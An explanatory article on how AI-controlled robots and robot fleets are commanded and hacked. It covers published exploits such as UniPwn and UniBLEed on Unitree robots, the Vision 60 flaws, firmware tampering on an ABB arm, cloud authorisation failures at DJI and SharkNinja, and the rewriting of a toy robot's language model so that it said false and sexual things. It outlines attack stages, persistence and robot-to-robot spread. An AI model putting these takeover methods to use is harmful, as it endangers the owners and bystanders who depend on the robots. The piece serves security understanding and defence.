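# Hacking of AI-Controlled Robots and Who Holds Power over Automated Systems

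## What is an AI-controlled robot, and who can give it orders?

An AI-controlled robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world and uses a learned model to choose its actions, at least in part. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Driverless taxis, many drones, and the humanoid robots that companies now sell to factories and households fit this description, but a factory arm that repeats one fixed path does not.

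Most of these robots take orders over a network, so they have the same weaknesses as other networked computers, but they can also walk, drive or lift. Someone who breaks into a robot may be able to steer it, stop it or watch through its cameras. The company that built the robot can often do the same without breaking in. Both are possible because of the route an order takes from a person to the robot's motors.

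### One order, from voice to motor

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a humanoid robot to carry a box to the door. Most of the following steps will happen, though products arrange them differently and some skip one or two.

The user, here the warehouse worker, gives the order through an interface. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys the interfaces used for four-legged robots: handheld controllers and tablets on Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, virtual-reality headsets, and web pages. According to *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's sales page for its household humanoid, owners can assign chores by pressing a button or speaking. The owner or the operator (the person or organization that directs robots in use, who may not own them) decides who gets a user account and can usually override users' orders.

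An order may go straight from the interface to the robot, or it may pass through a cloud service, usually on the maker's own servers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and maps a system made up of a phone app, cloud services and the robot itself. When commands run through the maker's servers, the maker could read them, alter them or send its own. 1X advertises remote access as a feature of its robot, NEO. Owners can book a 1X employee to guide NEO through a chore it has not learned. The employee puts on a virtual-reality headset and takes over the robot's body and cameras (Fortune, 2026). When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, it did none of its tasks on its own.

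Governments can also give orders through the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles regulates driverless vehicles in that state. Under the rules in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it. A fleet here means all the robots that share a maker's software, cloud service or command system. The official sends the order to the company, which relays it to the vehicles. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

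A motor cannot act directly on an order such as "carry this box to the door", so a planning model first breaks it into steps: find the box, walk to it, grip it, and so on. One such model is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which developers call over the internet. It can run Google searches as it plans, and it passes each movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the older design, separate modules handled perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the single model as becoming dominant in general-purpose robots. The planning model's supplier also has some control over the robot. It gives no orders in the usual sense, but a new version of its model may carry out the same order differently, and if it withdraws the service, the robot has no planner.

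The plan then has to reach the rest of the robot. Many robots use ROS 2 for this, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of messaging software and tools. One program publishes a message, such as a walking speed, and any program that subscribes to messages of that type receives it. The G1 uses a version of ROS 2 whose support ended in May 2023. The first ROS put this flexibility above everything else, "at the cost of security" (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). ROS 2 can encrypt messages and check which program is sending them and what that program may do, but whoever configures the robot has to switch these features on (ROS 2, *Setting up security*). If nobody does, a program that can reach the robot's internal network can send a walking speed as easily as the planning model can. The engineer who put the system together therefore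 holds the power at this step, and may work for the maker, the operator or a contractor.

Boston Dynamics built a stricter arrangement into Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. A program that wants to move Spot must log in, synchronise its clock with the robot's and acquire what Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* calls a lease. *Lease Service* describes the lease as a digital token that represents ownership of the robot for the purpose of commanding it. Only one program can hold the lease at a time, and it must keep sending signals to show that it is still in contact. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease goes stale and another program may take it. The holder can also issue sub-leases. For example, a program that has taken over from the operator's tablet passes a sub-lease to the navigation software, which passes one to the service that moves the legs. If the tablet then sends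 a command, the robot rejects it because the tablet's lease is now the older one. A program can also take the lease by force while another is using it, but Boston Dynamics tells developers to reserve this for a human who knows what they are taking control from.

The motor controller turns "walk forward" into joint movements. A four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, which is too fast to rely on a person or a distant server. Sabouri notes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make the robot miss a step on the stairs. The balancing software therefore runs on the robot itself. The maker usually writes this software, and few users ever see it.

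Readings from the cameras and joints flow in the opposite direction. The motor controller uses them to keep the robot upright, and the planning model uses them to check whether the box has arrived. The robot may also send copies elsewhere. Mayoral-Vilches recorded persistent connections over which the G1 sent data about its state to outside servers. Because every later movement depends on these readings, anyone who can falsify them can change what the robot does without giving it an order.

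### Owners, operators, makers and suppliers

A robot's owner, operator and user tend to be different people or organisations. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), a leased Spot robot remains the company's "sole and exclusive property". The customer operates the robot, and may let only authorised people with adequate training use it. If the customer defaults, Boston Dynamics may repossess the robot wherever it is. American police forces that lease a Spot must adopt a policy on its use and publish that policy before delivery.

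The AI may come from yet another company. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. An article of the same title by Blanco (2026) reports on a trial in which Apollo 2 humanoids, built by the American company Apptronik, sorted metal brackets and assembled parts kits on a Mercedes-Benz line with a 96% success rate. DeepMind supplied the model, Apptronik the body and Mercedes-Benz the workplace, so three companies contributed to what the robots did. Google has also shown its planning model steering a Spot robot to fetch a snack, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

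These parties will not always want the same thing. A household may want privacy while the maker wants video for training, and a taxi company may want its cars on a street that the fire brigade wants empty. Laws and contracts set out who should prevail, but who prevails in the moment depends on a few technical arrangements that determine whose commands the robot accepts and who can lock the others out.

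### Authentication, root access, firmware and signing keys

Authentication means checking who is sending a command before obeying it. According to Boston Dynamics' customer white paper *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), a person needs a named account with a password of at least 12 characters to drive a Spot, and the robot allows six login attempts a minute per account. Ordinary users can operate the robot, but only administrators can change its settings. Sabouri stresses that a check at one point on the path does not automatically cover the next. An app may require a password while the Bluetooth link underneath it accepts commands from anybody in range.

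Root access is full control of a computer, including the power to replace its software. Someone who steals a warehouse worker's password can make a robot deliver a box to the wrong door, while someone with root access can replace the robot's walking program, erase the record of the change and lock the worker out.

Firmware is the software built into a device, and the maker usually replaces it through updates. Each Spot update is a single file containing the robot's complete software, and the customer's administrator chooses when to install it. Unitree advertises the G1 as receiving continuous updates over the air. An update can change almost anything about a robot, including its top speed and the list of people whose commands it accepts. Some firmware comes from companies other than the robot's maker. When Spot starts up, the first code to run comes from Intel and the motherboard's manufacturer.

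A signing key is the secret that marks an update or a command as genuine. Boston Dynamics signs every Spot release with a key that only it holds. The robot checks the signature before installing the release, and it stops working if it later finds that somebody has altered the software. The company keeps the keys for the start-up software in a dedicated security device and gives no supplier access to them. These protections are a serious obstacle for an intruder, and they also give Boston Dynamics final control over the robot. A customer can change the passwords, cut Spot off from the internet and block the maker's remote service login, but cannot replace the maker's software with their own. Anyone who held the release key, including a thief, could write an update that any Spot would accept as genuine.

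### Why a safe robot can be insecure

Safety means that nobody is harmed by accident, and security means that nobody is harmed on purpose. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules, which Sabouri compares to a 15-kilogram weight falling 1.5 metres. A collision hurts just as much whether a worn-out sensor or an intruder caused it, but ruling out each cause requires quite different evidence.

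Engineers who certify a machine as safe want to know how often its parts fail, what mistakes people make around it, and whether it then stops harmlessly. California requires makers of driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase (500,000 for heavy trucks) and to prepare a structured case that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Because ordinary traffic produces mishaps more or less at random, a long record of safe driving is good evidence about the risk of accidents, but it is poor evidence about the risk from intruders, who look for a condition that testing never covered and then create it on every vehicle they can reach.

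A safety certificate also depends on the robot running the same software that the engineer examined. A speed limit in software protects bystanders only while nobody can rewrite it. Boston Dynamics says that Spot checks software signatures at start-up partly to ensure that its safety functions work properly. Mayoral-Vilches writes that a security failure in a robot can lead directly to a safety incident.

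Some safety features even add ways to command a robot. For good reasons, the California DMV requires that firefighters and other first responders have access to a manual override on driverless vehicles, but somebody can also use that override to command the vehicle. Other safety features give limited protection against deliberate interference. Spot's login keeps strangers out, and its software lease is partly meant, according to Boston Dynamics, to keep accidental commands from disturbing whoever is at the controls. The lease works well for that purpose, but it does much less to stop someone who has already logged in and wants to interfere, because that person can take the lease by force.

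### Three kinds of compromise

Robots can go wrong through human intent in three ways, which call for different defences.

In the case most people have in mind, the robot carries out an intruder's orders, for example because of a stolen password or a security check the maker left out.

An attacker can also stop or mislead a robot without commanding it, for example by jamming its radio link or feeding its sensors false signals. Boston Dynamics aims to prevent both "unauthorized operation or disruption". Passwords and signatures do not prevent jamming, and interrupting a robot can be at least as dangerous as taking control of it if the robot is halfway up a staircase or in the fast lane of a motorway.

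Someone with valid access can misuse a robot without breaking in. Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to use Spot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. The robot's accounts cannot enforce this rule, because an authorised user who drives Spot at a stranger sends the same sort of commands as one who drives it up to a leaking pump. The contract, the law and the prospect of losing the robot restrain the user instead. Anyone in the chain of control can misuse a robot in this way. A maker's employee might look through a home robot's cameras out of curiosity, or an official might declare an emergency zone to keep driverless cars away from a demonstration.

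A human guard who receives an improper order can refuse it, or at least ask who gave it. Some AI models also refuse certain requests, but only requests that pass through them. A command that enters at a lower level, such as the messaging software or the motor controller, bypasses the model, so the model's training has no effect on it. The robot then carries out commands from whoever controls the command channel. Anyone assessing a robot, and especially a fleet, therefore needs to know who controls that channel and who can take it over.

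## How does an intruder take control of a single robot?

An intruder can take over a robot without touching its AI model. Researchers who have broken into robots from Unitree, Ghost Robotics and the industrial company ABB mostly used ordinary software mistakes, such as a missing login or a secret key that every unit shares. A complete takeover has roughly six stages:

1. The intruder reaches an interface, meaning any point where the robot accepts data from outside, such as a Bluetooth link, a Wi-Fi network or a cable socket.
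2. The intruder passes the identity check, finds a way around it, or discovers that there is none.
3. The intruder gets the robot to run a program of their choosing, often by sending a name or a setting that badly written software executes as an instruction.
4. If that program has limited rights, the intruder looks for another flaw that gives root access.
5. The intruder commands the motors. Root access on one computer may not be enough for this, because some robots have a separate computer for walking and balance.
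6. The intruder arranges to stay, so that neither a restart nor an update removes them.

Real attacks often skip some of these steps. The best-known attack on Unitree's robots gives an intruder root access as soon as their code runs, and the flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 let an intruder drive the robot without running any code on it.

### UniPwn and the Bluetooth set-up service

A new robot has no Wi-Fi connection, so its owner needs another way to give it the network's name and password. Unitree's robots, like many others, receive these details over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that uses this set-up service to gain root access to the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree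 Robots* (2025), it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. All four models have the flaw because they share firmware, as NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* records. (NVD is the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and a CVE number identifies one publicly catalogued flaw.)

Four protections should have stopped the attack, the first of which was encryption. The robot accepted only encrypted set-up messages, but Unitree had built the same key into every unit, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could send valid messages to all the others. After July 2025 nobody had to extract it, because Makris had posted it on X. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own keys, as Sabouri notes, so a key stolen from one Spot should not work on another.

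After decrypting a message, the robot checked whether the sender was an authorised user by looking for a fixed word, which was also the same on every robot. This check proved only that the sender had the shared key, something the encryption had already proved. The formal severity rating assumes that an attacker must first log in as a user. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the advisory from a group of security researchers in Austin, Texas, calls this assumption somewhat misleading, since a sender with the key faces no real authentication.

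The robot then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking whether they contained anything else. An intruder could enter code in place of the password, and the robot would run it. If Unitree had checked both fields, an intruder with the key could still have moved the robot to a different network but could not have run code this way.

The system command also ran with root access, so the intruder's code did too. That root access would matter even if Unitree repaired the other failures. AHA! points out that a proper identity check would block strangers, but any authorised user could still turn permission to change the Wi-Fi settings into full control of the robot.

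Makris and Finisterre released a demonstration that only restarts the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a real attacker could also add a program to the start-up routine, copy data out, and block new firmware without the owner's knowledge. Blocking firmware is especially serious because makers usually remove intruders through an update. A compromised robot could also attack other robots within Bluetooth range. Makris was worried about the Nottinghamshire police in Britain, who had begun testing a Go2. He says they ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them before publication.

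Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) write in *Cybersecurity AI* that the security architecture of Unitree's G1 is the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. The G1 encrypts its configuration files and ties some of its protection to the individual machine, and they say the average robot does neither fully. Their comparison is rough. It lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, although the same paper describes the key that all units share. But if the ranking is even roughly right, Unitree is no more careless about security than most other robot makers.

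Unitree handled the report badly at first. The researchers contacted the company on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked again on 7 October and found that recent updates did not address the flaw. AHA!'s advisory lists no later release that fixes it.

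The company's dealings with researchers then improved. It opened a formal programme for reporting flaws in November 2025. Laflamme reported further Go2 flaws that autumn and found the company's security staff prompt and respectful, though stretched very thin (*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, 2026).

In August 2026, however, Laflamme disclosed a new route through the Bluetooth service into the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. An intruder within Bluetooth range can gain root access without pairing or a password, according to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the route can lead to the computer that controls the robot's walking. The Hacker News could not find a firmware release that Unitree had confirmed as a fix.

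Fixing one flaw may also leave others that let an intruder take control. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate audit of the Go2, lists ten flaws, including built-in keys, predictable set-up messages and leaked Wi-Fi passwords. Its central argument is that these flaws reinforce one another. For instance, an intruder can use a leaked password to join the network and from there reach a weak check elsewhere. The audit also found that someone with physical access could copy the robot's complete firmware through a maintenance port and load an altered version, without needing Bluetooth.

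### The Vision 60: driving a robot without breaking into its software

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics builds for harsh conditions. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, published on 27 July 2026, discloses three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app and in the app's connection to the robot. INCIBE rates all three as high in severity. None involves planting a program on the robot.

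In CVE-2026-12989, neither the robot's web administration page nor the software interface behind it requires a login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can therefore watch through its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. UniPwn, by contrast, requires an intruder to defeat an identity check and then inject code.

CVE-2026-12990 lets a second controller connect to the robot during the operator's session. The robot accepts several sessions at once and does not properly check that each one comes from a genuine app. An intruder with a modified copy of the app can intercept the live video and issue some commands, while the real operator stays connected and sees no sign of the intruder. Spot's one-at-a-time lease addresses part of this problem.

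The vulnerability CVE-2026-12991 lets an intruder take over a robot and prevent its operator from regaining control. The robot and its controller exchange messages without cryptographic proof of who sent them or that they arrived unaltered. An intruder on the same network can therefore place their own computer between the two, disconnect the operator's controller and send commands in its place.

The silent second controller can be worse than the lockout on some jobs. An operator who suspects nothing may walk the robot through a secure site for an hour while a stranger watches the video. A lockout at least alerts the operator, who can then warn the people nearby.

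In all three cases the intruder must already be on the robot's local network, so the robot's protection depends partly on how hard that network is to join. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an earlier advisory on version 0.27.2, describes a network that was not very hard to join. Researchers found the robot's Wi-Fi credentials inside the control app, along with others that gave full control through remote login. The network sockets on the robot's body accepted any device, so someone could plug in their own wireless access point and connect through it. An attacker could also record traffic between the robot and the tablet, imitate the tablet and send any valid command. INCIBE does not state whether version 5.5.0 still has these weaknesses.

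Ghost Robotics does not appear to have published a fix for the 2026 flaws. INCIBE's advisory reads "No solution has been reported at this time", and so does the official record for the open control page, which INCIBE published on the same day. A link labelled as a patch in that record leads only to INCIBE's advisory. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation of the flaw.

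### Why robots accept messages from any device on their network

According to the 2025 advisory, the Vision 60 also runs ROS 2 without authentication by default, so any device that gets onto its network can read all its data. Many other robots leave ROS 2's optional protections off too, because of how the software works.

ROS 2 has no central server that decides which programs may take part. It usually sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that lets programs on the same network find one another and exchange messages directly. Engineers can connect a laptop or a new camera and start using the robot's data at once. If they turn security on, they must first create a certificate for each participant and specify what it may read and send. Many robots are also based on laboratory prototypes, built where everyone on the network was a colleague. Attempts to add security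 to the first ROS were never developed or maintained well enough, according to *Securing Swarms* (2025).

Leaving messages unchecked does limited harm while the robot's network is a cable inside its body. The risk grows when a maker connects that network to Wi-Fi so that owners can use a phone app. Any phone, laptop or smart plug on the same Wi-Fi may then be able to send the robot messages that its designers expected only from its own parts.

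In October 2025, two days after their Unitree Go2 arrived, Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found a way to run a program on it as root. The robot lets owners program actions by assembling ready-made blocks in a phone app. The part of the robot that receives these programs did not check who had sent them or whether the sender was allowed to, a flaw that VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* records as CVE-2026-27509. Any device on the network could therefore send the robot a program. The robot stored it and linked it to a button combination on the handheld controller, and the program ran when somebody pressed those buttons.

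The need for a button press limits the intruder, who has to get hold of the controller or wait for the owner to use it. But it also lets the attack persist, because the program remains on the robot and the owner sets it off again by using the controller in what looks like the normal way.

Unitree asked Laflamme and Peng to try the attack on a newer firmware version, 1.1.11. The attack failed because that version no longer exposed the relevant message channels. On the same day, the researchers found another way to reach the same code, by altering the action blocks that the phone app stores. The robot still ran programs as root without checking that they were safe. Unitree told them that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, contains patches, and it now reviews programs more strictly before users can share them in its marketplace. Laflamme expects the message flaw to remain in the EDU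 version because of that product's purpose. A robot for teaching and research is presumably less useful if buyers cannot send it their own programs.

Switching on the security features would have stopped a stranger on the Wi-Fi from sending these messages, but it would not stop every intruder. As *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains, the protections cover messages only after they have entered the secure channel, and they cannot establish whether a reading matches the robot's physical state. An intruder with root access to one of the robot's computers can also use the certificates stored there. Their messages will then pass every check because they appear to come from a legitimate part of the robot.

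### Small changes that nobody notices

An intruder can also change a robot's movements by an amount too small to see. In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues attacked a widely used ABB controller connected to a six-jointed factory arm in a safety cage. The installation cost about $75,000. The arm used no learned model, but AI-controlled robots have motor controllers too.

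The attackers started from the network without a valid account. They gained access to the main computer through either a built-in password or programming errors that let them run their own code. They then switched off the login system, restarted the controller, and uploaded software that would load at every start. The controller did not check whether its firmware came from ABB, so it accepted altered versions.

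To show what an intruder could do next, Quarta and colleagues changed a single number, the proportional gain for the arm's first joint. A joint controller repeatedly compares where the joint is with where it should be and applies a correction. The proportional gain sets how strong that correction is for an error of a given size. If the gain is too low, the joint reaches its target slowly and inaccurately, and badly chosen settings can also make it overshoot or swing out of control. The researchers halved the gain and commanded the arm to move in a straight line. It left its normal path by less than 2 millimetres.

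A person watching the arm would probably not notice an error of 2 millimetres, but in some work it can ruin a part. If the robot welds car bodies, a small error may weaken a joint that looks sound when the car leaves the factory. The intruder can do this without damaging the robot, and the consequences may appear months later, outside the factory.

The researchers also altered the screen of the handheld unit that operators use to control the arm. The screen showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. An operator who believed the screen might think it was safe to approach, while an intruder could start a program at any moment. This arm's emergency stop had its own wiring, so an operator who noticed a strange movement could still halt it. But a person standing next to the arm may not react in time to an unexpected movement.

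Some safety limits, such as maximum speed and brake timing, are settings in files that an intruder can edit. The controller reads them from files because the same type of controller must work with many different arms. Quarta and colleagues were particularly concerned about ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage and switches between manual and automatic mode in software instead of with a physical key. They had no YuMi to test and based this concern on studying its code.

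They did not carry out the most destructive attack either, because they lacked permission to risk breaking the robot. They only prepared the false calibration settings, which were intended to drive the joints past their physical limits. A technician who normally operated the arm looked at the settings and confirmed that they would destroy it. The technician's judgement is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the measured 2 millimetres.

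ABB confirmed all the flaws and either patched them or reduced their effect. The controller stored users' passwords in a form that anyone with access to the file could recover. ABB defended this design because the login system was meant more to prevent staff mistakes than to keep intruders out.

What an intruder can make a robot do also depends on the safety equipment around it. Trend Micro, a security company, and the Politecnico di Milano later studied a flaw in ROS-Industrial, open-source software for factory robots. When the safety system was wrongly configured, an attacker could move the arm so violently that its gripper fell off. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming*, an attacker would find it hard to cause damaging movements if the system were configured correctly, but could still cause small unintended ones and interrupt production.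 Safety systems are designed to stop movements that could immediately hurt someone or break something, so they can miss a small movement that puts a weld slightly out of place.

*ViSTR-GP* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on robots, points out that an intruder who alters controller settings can cause defective products while the robot's logs look normal. It therefore uses cameras, which are separate from the controller, to check the reported movements against the real ones. Even when somebody notices a deviation, an attack is not the obvious explanation. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, notes that worn parts, drifting settings and late control signals can disturb the same path from controller to motor. A factory whose welds are slightly off has good reason to call a mechanic first, and the mechanic may recalibrate the arm without removing the intruder's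 software.

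## How does one flaw open a whole fleet?

Robots of the same model tend to run the same software and report to the same cloud service, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them. If a factory finds an intruder in one robot arm, switching off that arm and carrying on with the others is often unsafe.

An intruder who has to stand next to each robot won't hack many in a day. That limit disappears if every robot accepts the same secret, if the maker's cloud service lets one customer command another customer's robot, or if a compromised robot can attack nearby robots.

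### The same secret in every robot

Makers usually install the same software on every robot they build. The robots then all share any password or encryption key in that software, as happened with the key behind UniPwn, unless the maker adds a step to give each robot its own.

The damage a shared secret can do depends on how the robots communicate. UniPwn's key was useful only within Bluetooth range, but a secret that works over the internet has no such limit. In a study by IOActive (2026), one login built into a robotic lawnmower led to 267 connected machines.

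The most damaging secret for a fleet to share is one that protects updates. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes seven models and series of robot vacuum that had a built-in key and downloaded code without checking whether it had been altered. An intruder could have used these flaws to send the vacuums malicious updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records a related weakness at Unitree. The company encrypts its firmware updates, but an attacker can obtain the material needed to decrypt an update, alter it and have the robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling in late February 2026. When INCIBE published the record, however, there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered package into Unitree's update process.

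Makers can avoid this problem by signing their updates, as Boston Dynamics does. The maker keeps the signing key, and the robots hold only a second key, which can be used to check that an update is genuine but not to sign one, so every robot can safely hold the same one.

### Cloud services that do not check who owns which robot

Giving each robot its own secret credential does not help if the maker's server fails to limit each customer to their own robots. A robot vacuum with a phone app keeps a connection open to that server, often using MQTT, a messaging standard for connected devices. A central program called a broker receives each robot's reports and passes commands back.

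The broker must check both who is connecting (authentication) and what each person or robot may read and send once connected (authorisation). If the maker leaves out authorisation, every customer's login works on everybody's robots. A single client with a valid login can then subscribe to all the messages on the broker (DroneXL, 2026).

Sammy Azdoufal came across this flaw in early 2026, when he tried to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved the robot was his. According to The Verge's report, reposted by Digitpatrox as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the servers also sent him data from other people's machines, and within nine minutes his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries.

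The reporter tested this on a Romo that a colleague was reviewing. Azdoufal needed only its serial number to see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and to get an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. He could not drive that robot or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had blocked this after he and The Verge contacted the company. He showed live video from his own vacuum without entering the security PIN. He says he had earlier tried remote control and video with a friend.

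So the demonstration showed access to the status and maps of thousands of vacuums. It didn't show control of thousands, though that is a fairly strong inference, since DJI conceded that the flaw could in theory have exposed live video. Fortune (2026) doesn't make this distinction clear when it reports that Azdoufal could tap into strangers' cameras and microphones with a few keystrokes. DJI said its investigation had traced nearly all the access to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

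DJI also stressed that the vacuums had always encrypted their traffic, but that encryption only stops outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server. Azdoufal had a valid login, and the server sent him the messages in readable form.

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found a similar mistake at SharkNinja, the American maker of Shark vacuums. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, SharkNinja had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. Someone who extracted one could send commands to other vacuums, which ran them with root access. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a penetration tester who called the flaw a classic confusion of authentication with authorisation.

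tokay0 tried the attack only on vacuums he had bought. With a certificate from one, he took over another of a different model and watched the video from its camera. He also monitored one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or about 44%, gave a reply that he interpreted, as Vacuum Wars puts it, as evidence that the device supported the command feature.

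The number of vacuums somebody could have hacked may be lower than 674,000, because tokay0 did not test whether those devices would carry out a command, or higher, because he watched only one region. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes him calling the exact number "difficult to estimate" and saying it was harder still to find out which devices held certificates with the excessive permissions. The figure is not a count of actual hacks, and Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

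Energize Lab's Eiliko, a small talking robot, is a different case because the intruder changed what the robot said. In October 2026 The Verge reported that Azdoufal had gained access to the service behind it. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) says he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. When a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and asked whether it shared what it heard, it answered that the reporter's secrets were safe, but Azdoufal had a transcript within minutes.

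He then rewrote the memory of the reporter's robot and changed how its language model responded. The robot called the reporter Martha, said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Some of the model's safeguards held, and it still advised against getting into a stranger's car when asked. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) describes the attack as a remote hijacking of the robot's personality.

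Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once. He may well be right, since the maker's service held data on all the robots, but the published evidence of changed behaviour comes from one robot. The evidence that outsiders could read the conversations is much broader.

Larger and more expensive robots have had cloud flaws too. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao say in the abstract of a December 2025 talk for the Chaos Computer Club that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. They presumably inferred "any" here as well, since researchers have good reason not to test this on strangers' robots. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, a researcher called bobdahacker reports critical flaws across the whole fleet of Pudu Robotics, whose robots carry food in restaurants.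 By this account, Pudu ignored emails until bobdahacker wrote to its biggest customers.

A maker can repair a cloud flaw for everyone at once. DJI's patches of 8 and 10 February required nothing from owners. DJI needed the second patch because the first had not reached all its servers. Azdoufal was still showing The Verge's reporter thousands of robots about half an hour after DJI told the publication that it had solved the problem. DJI fixed the separate flaw in the security PIN by late February and paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

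Owners can do very little until the maker acts. tokay0 says he reported the Shark flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja patched it on 20 July, about a week after he went public. During those months, a strong password and the latest firmware gave Shark owners no protection against the flaw, though they could take the vacuum offline.

### UniBLEed and robots that attack other robots

Security researchers often call a flaw "wormable", or self-spreading, if it lets one compromised robot compromise the next without human help. The intruder needs to reach only one robot directly.

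The best-documented example involving a humanoid is UniBLEed, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's G1 EDU that Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. It exploited flaws in the robot and a missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud.

To change a G1's Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, an intruder needed a key belonging to that robot. The robot gave an encrypted copy of the key to any nearby device because the owner's phone app needed a way to get it, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the copy. The mistake was in how that service handled requests. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that it decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the robot's Wi-Fi set-up code, where a memory error gave him root access.

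Each G1 had its own key this time, but a stranger could get the key to any G1 within Bluetooth range by requesting it from Unitree's server, so separate keys were hardly safer than one shared key.

A compromised G1 can use its own Bluetooth radio to repeat the attack on another, as Makris and Finisterre had said of robots infected through UniPwn. Laflamme showed this with two G1s in one room, but the test gives almost no information about how far an outbreak would spread. Novel Bits, a newsletter about Bluetooth, nevertheless said the attack could pass from robot to robot "and so on indefinitely".

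How far an attack spreads from one robot depends on how many others each compromised robot infects on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. If R is 2, the first robot infects two more, those two infect four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. That is two robots when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9.

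Nobody appears to have measured R for the G1. It must be close to zero for a humanoid in a house with no other humanoid nearby. In a warehouse or laboratory with dozens of them, it could easily exceed 1 until the attack ran out of uninfected robots. Bluetooth's short range would tend to keep the outbreak on one site, unless somebody moved an infected robot to another.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says this breaks the exact sequence he used to spread the attack. The Hacker News reports that an intruder now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The Bluetooth flaws are in the firmware and took longer to fix. According to Modern Robotics, Laflamme says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this. INCIBE lists versions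 up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

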